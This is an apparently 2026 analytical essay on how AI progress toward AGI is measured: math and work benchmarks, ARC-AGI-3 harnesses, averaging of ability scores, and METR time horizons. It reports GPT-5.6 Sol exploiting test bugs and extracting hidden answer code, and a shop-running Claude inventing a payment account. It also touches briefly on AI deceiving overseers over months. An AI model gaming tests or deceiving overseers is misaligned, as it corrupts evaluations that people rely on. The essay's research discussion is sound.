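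The order is reversed on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, where Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% to Astra's 97.6%. When the research group Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

That rise is real, but a change in the test exaggerates it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the original Tier 4, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the same model scored 72.5% on the revised version, which Astra took. The revised tier is also small. The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists scores on 41 private problems, so 97.6% means Astra solved 40. Fable 5.1 solved only one fewer problem than the older Fable 5, which scored 90.2%.

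### Finished work, judged blind

Exam takers get questions that someone has already chosen and made sure have answers, while professional work more often ends in a document or design that other people have to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to measure performance on such work. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the US economy and selected the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals from these 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take an expert seven hours on average. One task is to produce a one-page stage plan for a touring band that shows every amplifier, microphone and monitor.

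For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, including at least one by a person and one by an AI model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

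These figures count ties as successes, so a model equal to a professional would score above 50%. If the two tied a fifth of the time, for example, each would score 60%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, far above that, against professionals selected for a record of promotion and recognition. It was probably well above the median professional on the tasks in GDPval.

This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was Competent AGI, because the tasks leave out much of what professionals do. Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context of each task in the prompt, whereas professionals often have to work out what the task is. Models did worse when given less context. The benchmark also excludes work that involves talking to other people, using proprietary software or relying heavily on unwritten knowledge. And a win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. An accountant may be worse than a colleague, despite usually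 producing better spreadsheets, if they occasionally invent a figure.

More recent models are harder to compare with people. OpenAI's July table for GPT-5.6 lists a score for GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis, instead of one for GDPval. GDPval-AA uses the same 220 tasks but compares models' work with that of other models. It produces Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, human experts' work rated about 1,000 points on the scale used that summer. GPT-5.5 had 1,494, which by the usual Elo formula means an expected score of about 94% against the experts, counting a tie as half a win. In OpenAI's direct comparison it scored 84.9%, even with ties counted as full wins. Either the ratings exaggerate its lead over people, or the two tests' tools and judges differ too much for their results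 to be interchangeable.

The current version, v2.1, no longer has a human anchor. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* instead fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, ahead of Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,830, though the margins of error overlap. The ranking can help someone choose a model, but it doesn't directly measure how any of the models compares with a professional.

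### Whether checkable answers explain the pattern

Astra scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on FrontierMath Tier 4, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored about 45 points lower than Sol on GDPval-AA. This fits 吴's view that Astra does best where the rules are clear and a machine can check the answer. A simpler explanation for the drop may be that Astra stopped working too early. It averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1.

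Other results fit 吴's view less well. Artificial Analysis also tests models on simulated projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Astra gained about 90 points on these, with better marks for the quality of its analysis and worse ones for presentation, although judging an analysis takes at least as much expertise as judging a slide. Astra scored only 57.9% in OpenAI's table on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of complex computing tasks that software checks automatically. Success on such tasks is easy to recognise, but they can still be too long or too messy for the model.

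Scores also depend on how a benchmark gives credit. Astra passed 41.4% of the tasks on AutomationBench, the benchmark of routine office work. It scored 69% on Artificial Analysis's version, which gives credit for each objective completed within a task. Because the 69% includes credit for partly finished tasks, it does not make Astra comparable to an employee who finishes 69% of their tasks.

### Problems nobody had solved

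For an open research problem, the comparison group is everyone who has tried it. The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions, and generations of mathematicians had failed to settle it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an internal model had produced a proof and that Astra had then formalised it, translating it into a language exact enough for a program to check every step. Readers of a formal proof don't have to trust the model that wrote it, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

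AGI Society distinguishes the internal model's abilities from Astra's. The internal model is relevant to whether AI of this ability exists anywhere and what OpenAI could do with it. Only Astra is relevant to what a customer could do that month, and checking a proof is much less impressive than finding one.

Astra has also made some discoveries. When OpenAI tested whether the model could exploit recent software flaws, it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Exploits are quick to check because they either work or they don't, and OpenAI is reporting both flaws to the software's maintainers. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI also published two new results on the gaps between prime numbers to support its claim that the model advances mathematics.

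Discoveries like these show the best a system can do, but not how often it does it. The Navier–Stokes proof could have come from a model that solves one open problem in three or from one that solves one in a thousand. People also chose the problem, which was already famous, so solving it did not test the ability to see which question is worth years of work. That ability is often part of a Nobel Prize winner's skill.

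### One attempt or the best of many

Allowing several attempts can make the same system look much more expert. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. Sol's score rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. OpenAI's main table is also selective, though less so, because it lists each model's highest score across reasoning-effort settings. On a test with 41 problems, taking the best of several runs can easily add a problem or two to the score.

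Extra attempts are most useful when someone can tell which one succeeded. This is easy to check for a mathematical proof or a software exploit, so a system that fails nine times out of ten may still be very valuable to a mathematician or an attacker. With a legal memo or a marketing plan, someone has to read all the versions and choose. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts instead. They also trained a separate model to grade the work, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement among the experts themselves. That is good enough to be useful, but much less reliable than a proof checker.

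People face both standards too. Prize committees judge scientists by their best work and ignore the failed experiments, so it is fair to judge an AI system's research the same way, as long as someone can pick out the successes. A pharmacist, however, has to get every prescription right. For arguments about risk, the best of many attempts is the right measure of a hacker who can easily retry. A single attempt is closer to the right measure of a system that has to deceive its overseers and would be shut down if they caught it once.

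## Breadth, and how uneven abilities are added up

An AI system can outdo experts in mathematics and still forget every conversation once it ends. Whether it counts as general depends partly on whether its skill in mathematics can make up for its poor memory, and anyone who measures breadth with a single score has to make an assumption about that.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a score of 57%, which is the sum of its scores on ten broad abilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors took these abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many kinds of test and working out which results tend to rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow abilities such as recalling a story at the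 bottom. Each broad ability is worth 10 points, divided among its narrower abilities, and a system that earns all 100 points counts as AGI.

The paper describes tasks and gives examples rather than setting a fixed exam, and anyone can test a system by hand and judge whether it passes. To check long-term memory, a tester might ask the system to summarise the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. To check adaptation, the tester can use a card-sorting test in which the system must work out an unstated rule from simple feedback on each attempt.

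| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

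GPT-5 gets 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, so 42 of the 43 points it lacks are for other abilities. The scale stops at the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult, so a model that settled the Navier–Stokes problem would get the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5. Much of the progress of 2026 therefore could not show up in the score.

The website of *A Definition of AGI* lists only these two models, so it is unclear where the systems of late 2026 stand on this scale. Other test results cannot settle this, because when AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence in September 2026, it found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the dimensions those tests cover.

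Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice. If storing memories counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to 51%. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% overall but zero on storing memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability.

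Developers often use a model's strong ability to make up for a weak one, which *A Definition of AGI* calls a "capability contortion". For example, they put a whole project's files into the context window, the text a model can take in at once, because the model cannot retain what it learned in earlier sessions. They also let the model search the web because it recalls facts unreliably. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such workarounds give a brittle illusion of generality, and that long contexts require too much computation and become too confusing for the model when work builds up over days or weeks.

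### When one ability is zero

GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities, each out of 100, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary average is 57. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average is too forgiving because it lets strength in one ability cancel out a complete lack of another. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

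M(*p*) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

At *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more weight to the weakest abilities. At *p* = 0.5, GPT-5 gets about 49%. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak abilities pull down even more. Fourati's "coherence" score is the average of M(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this score, GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

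His table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 instead of 0 because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number before multiplying. The 16 is an artefact of the number he chose, and a replacement 100 times smaller would have produced about 10. The coherence score is much less sensitive to this choice and would still be about 22% with true zeros.

A zero in even one ability lowers the coherence score sharply. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn about a system with full marks for nine abilities and nothing for storing memories. Its ordinary average is 90%, but its coherence score is only about 36%. Raising a single zero can also have a large effect. Fourati considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for storing memories and is otherwise identical. The ordinary average rises from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean rises from 0 to 54.

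A bigger problem is that the result depends on how the abilities are grouped. If storing and retrieving memories counted as one ability, GPT-5 would score 20 out of 100 for it, the zero would disappear, and the geometric mean of the resulting nine abilities would be about 54, even though the model had not changed. Splitting abilities can have the opposite effect. GPT-5 scores 60 out of 100 for auditory processing but zero for rhythm and for judging music, so the geometric mean of that ability's parts would be zero.

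Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC puzzles. Versions of the model scored about 10% to 18%, which is closer to his measure's 24% than to the 58% he gives for the ordinary average. This is weak evidence, because the puzzle scores and his measure reflect different things, and ARC-AGI-2 does not test whether a system remembers anything the next day.

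Neither average is right for every purpose. The ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, while the geometric mean treats every ability as essential. A personal assistant that forgets its instructions every night has a serious defect, but a program that looks for software flaws doesn't need a sense of rhythm.

### General intelligence as a correlation

Psychologists also use "general intelligence" for the statistical tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for this pattern in AI by treating 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests. He used principal component analysis to find the general factor, which is the single combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In people, the general factor typically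 accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Among the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, it accounted for 90%.

Part of that 90% arises because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. Among models released close together, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% from April to September 2024. Krakauer thinks this fall happened because companies moved away from a shared approach of larger networks and more data, and started to specialise. However, each of these periods has only seven models. The figure dropped further to 64% after September 2024, but that result is based on four models and four benchmarks, which is too little data to confirm that a second factor has appeared.

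The general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how evenly one model's abilities are spread, so these results do not mean that AI systems became narrower. If every model scored zero for storing memories, memory would explain none of the differences between them, and the general factor could still explain close to 100% of them. So the AGI score can rise while the general factor weakens.

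### Learning instead of skill

François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, objects to treating any collection of skills as intelligence. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that developers can produce skill at a task with enough training data, as Krakauer also notes, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a system is more intelligent the less built-in knowledge and practice it needs to reach a high level on unfamiliar tasks. A system that scored 57% on the ten abilities but could learn the rest in a week might then be more intelligent than one that could not improve on 80%.

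ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure this kind of learning through games that come without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours and a set of legal actions on each turn. The score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with the human baseline, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

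The baseline is above the typical player's level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored under 0.5%. In one common failure, a model understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. Scores then rose very quickly.

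| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Highest score listed by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures in the last column come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% score came from a run with the Provider Adapter. The November figures for the Standard harness come from two posts by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead on the highest scores, but Fable 5.2 leads by almost nine points in the Standard harness, so which model comes first depends on the harness.

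ARC Prize found that once the strongest models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as a person. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

Good performance on static puzzles does not guarantee any of this. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, which is not interactive, but only 5.8% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3.

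### What the harness contributes

The argument over harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly and found two causes in the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

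ARC Prize replied that a single standard set-up keeps comparisons fair, according to the technology site The Decoder. By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter.

The adapter's memory features can affect scores more than the model's reasoning effort does. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The article also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the first score used the adapter and the second used the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

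Zeng and colleagues went further than OpenAI with a harness called Schema, which has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' weights, the numbers learned in training, did not change. When a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again with a stronger model or setting and counted the better result.

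Chollet's definition suggests distinguishing these harnesses by whether they give a model new knowledge about how to solve a game. The adapter keeps the model's own reasoning, which adds no such knowledge. Schema supplies a method that people invented, so some of the credit for the score belongs to them. The adapter is therefore much easier to defend than Schema as a way to measure how well a model learns by itself. All three harnesses are relevant to what people can do with an existing model, and Schema shows that a low official score in July was a poor guide to what the same models could do with better software.

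Krakauer doubts that anyone can measure a model's intelligence apart from its tools. He compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing a literate person without letting them write anything down. The comparison is fair for memory aids but less convincing for Schema, because a person who received the winning strategy with the test paper would not get full credit for finding it.

ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out much of the practice that Chollet's definition is supposed to count, because it counts a model's actions within a game but not its training. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company may have trained it on similar puzzles, though not necessarily on the test itself. On Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi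 K3. If targeted training explains part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, the later models learned less efficiently than their action counts suggest. Many of the human testers presumably had practice too, from playing video games.

### Whether tests made for people suit machines

A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a few tests because human abilities tend to go together. An adult who can do calculus can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday. GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for storing memories, so the usual inference from one ability to another fails. Krakauer is cautious about treating models like human test-takers because developers design each model to improve on the last, train models on overlapping text, and optimise them for known benchmarks.

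Failing a human test can also mean less for a machine than for a person. GPT-5 lost some of its points for speed on reaction times and on how fast it can draw circles with a mouse. A blind mathematician would lose most of the points for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

Hendrycks and his co-authors use human tests because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also want to test abilities one at a time, so that a strength in one does not mask a weakness in another. If one ability no longer predicts another, testers need to check more of them separately, and a broad set of tests does that. This reasoning supports the profile of separate scores better than the total score, because it does not explain why slow mouse movements should keep a system from being AGI.

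Lists of gaps in AI's abilities also go out of date. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd gave AI's inability to finish a children's Pokémon game as one reason to doubt that AGI had arrived. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has since completed Pokémon FireRed using only screen images.

### Which gaps limit the danger

A narrow system can be dangerous, so a low score for breadth is not much reassurance about risk. Perfect hearing and speed would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 68% without making it noticeably better at finding software flaws. Expert knowledge of viruses, however, could make a system much more dangerous without raising its total, because the knowledge score covers only what well-educated people generally know.

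Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part. The comparison is reasonable for some dangers. A system trying to stay hidden for months would need to remember what it had done and which lies it had told, so poor long-term memory would be a real obstacle. But the comparison holds only for tasks that require the weak ability, and only if nothing else can replace it. Saved notes and summaries already make up for some of the missing memory within a single ARC game, although success there is not evidence that they would be enough for months of deception.

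## Autonomy, measured by how long a system works alone

A system can stay hidden for months, run a company or finish a research project only if it keeps working when nobody is there to correct it. Most definitions of powerful AI call this autonomy, but the word can mean either what a system can do without help or what its users permit it to do without asking them.

### Ability and permission

One programmer might approve every command a coding agent runs, while another gives the same agent a password and leaves it to work unsupervised overnight. The agent has more autonomy in the second case, but it is no more capable.

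Morris and colleagues rate AI performance by comparing it with that of skilled adults, and they use a separate scale for how people divide work with an AI system.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching on paper |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Checking grammar |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising a set of documents |
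| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals | Training with a chess program |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does parts of the work | Using AI to advance research on protein folding |
| 5: Agent | The AI works with full autonomy | A personal assistant that acts alone |

More capable systems make the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people don't have to allow it. A hospital could permanently use a superhuman diagnostic system only as a consultant. People can also give a system more autonomy than it can handle.

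Amodei's requirement that powerful AI can finish tasks lasting days or weeks is about what a system is able to do alone, whereas Forrester's "close supervision" is about what it is allowed to do alone, although people usually supervise a system closely because it makes mistakes. The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's Charter could mean either. Both matter for risk, because restricting a system's permissions limits the harm it can do, but less reliably if the system is good enough at hacking to get round the restrictions.

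### Tasks timed on people

The best-known measure of a system's ability to work alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

The study began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

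METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks. Their recorded attempts totaled 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times their successful attempts took, though the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, in a harness that gave it tools, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

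Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results. Their formula can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. To find the 80% horizon, one looks for the value of *t* at which the curve passes through 80%.

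By this measure, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months, partly because they recovered better from mistakes. In 12 of the 31 failed GPT-4 attempts the researchers read, the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failed attempts, but it gave up too early in half of the 32.

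Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system runs for two hours. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart could safely delegate more than the 50% figure suggests.

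METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a single thousand-hour task, because the problems could be divided among a thousand people. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The figures for 2026

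At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured, at 4 hours and 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours within three months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this prediction was much too conservative (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

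METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January, when it announced the suite, that it had timed people on just five of them. Technical choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

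Cheating made the problem much worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the summer, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how one treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
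|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, who wants the work done properly. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate what Sol can do. For someone worried about loss of control, skill at finding loopholes is itself dangerous.

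*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. According to The Information's account of the results, cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

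That conflicts with Huxiu's September essay, which gave Astra about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. METR's pages give neither figure for Astra, and 12 hours is METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, so the essay may have attributed an older model's result to Astra. A working week is the better-supported figure, although it is second-hand and has no confidence interval.

The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

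### How reliability changes the verdict

GPT-5, for example, has a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), another LessWrong post. METR's page gives the same 50% figure.

Rearranging the formula gives (h/t)^β = p/(1 − p), where the right-hand side is the odds of success. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1. The 50% horizon is 137 minutes and the 80% horizon is 25 minutes, so (137/25)^β = 4 and β is about 0.815. At 99% the odds are 99 to 1, so *h/t* is 99^(1/0.815), or about 281. Dividing 137 minutes by 281 gives a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds.

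| Required chance of success | GPT-5's horizon on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |

Suppose powerful AI is defined as AI that "can do an hour's skilled work alone". The curve puts GPT-5's chance of completing a one-hour task at 66%. GPT-5 therefore meets the definition if "can do" means succeeding more than half the time, but not if it means succeeding at least four times out of five.

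The same calculation works for Huxiu's figures, whichever model they belong to. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, and 720/70 is 10.3, which makes β about 0.595. Then 99^(1/0.595) is roughly 2,270, and 12 hours divided by 2,270 is 19 seconds. So a system that could do tasks that take a human 12 hours at 50% reliability would manage only tasks that take a human about 20 seconds at 99%.

Both 99% figures are extrapolations that extend the curve well beyond the two points used to calculate it. They look suspicious because they imply that the model with the 12-hour horizon is less reliable than GPT-5 on very short tasks. METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to faulty ones. If a bug made two tasks in a hundred impossible, even a perfect system could score at most 98%.

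The shape of the curve is also doubtful in the relevant range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The calculation from GPT-5's 25 minutes down to 29 seconds crosses nearly all of this flat stretch, so the true figure could be quite different from 29 seconds.

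High reliability still matters when a system works alone, because mistakes accumulate. A system with a 99% chance of doing each task correctly has only a 37% chance of completing 100 independent tasks without a mistake. Mistakes matter less if the system notices and corrects them.

Astra's reported 50% horizon of one working week covers the "hours" and "days" in Amodei's definition, but not yet the "weeks". Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, Astra's 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours, or about a day's work.

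### Office work and a shop

The computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are closer to most jobs than programming puzzles are. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These figures measure how long the AI took, so they are not time horizons.

Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of routine office work, and 69% on Artificial Analysis's version, which gives credit for partly finished tasks. The versions may differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with Astra often doing most of a task and leaving out a part. If so, it is hard to leave Astra to work alone, because somebody has to find the missing part.

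In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) gave agents a harder test, covering eleven fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12%. They designed the test to be at the frontier of AI ability and left out industries such as insurance and property, so the score doesn't estimate how much of an average office's work AI could do.

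Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. This result is more relevant to replacing workers than a higher score on a cleaner test, because it comes from trying the current best models on tasks that somebody needed done. However, one research group's standards may not be typical.

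Running a business also involves customers, money and mistakes with lasting effects. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month that year. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over a messaging service, while people did the physical work. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

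In a second phase later that year, the shop largely stopped losing money with newer models and better tools. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures in the harness that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. An agent that needs such a checklist may still be able to work alone once it has one. Both phases used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the early blunders are more useful as examples of possible failures than as evidence of how current models would fail.

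### Whether clean tasks overstate autonomy

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions, everything needed to do them, and results that software can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR rejects that reading and says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score.

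Several results suggest that performance on clean tasks overstates what AI can do alone. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that models do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of scored automatically.

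The measured horizon also depends heavily on which people are timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed real repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If the same ratio applied to longer tasks, a working week for a newcomer would be two to eight hours for someone who knew the project. METR therefore describes its horizons as closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do.

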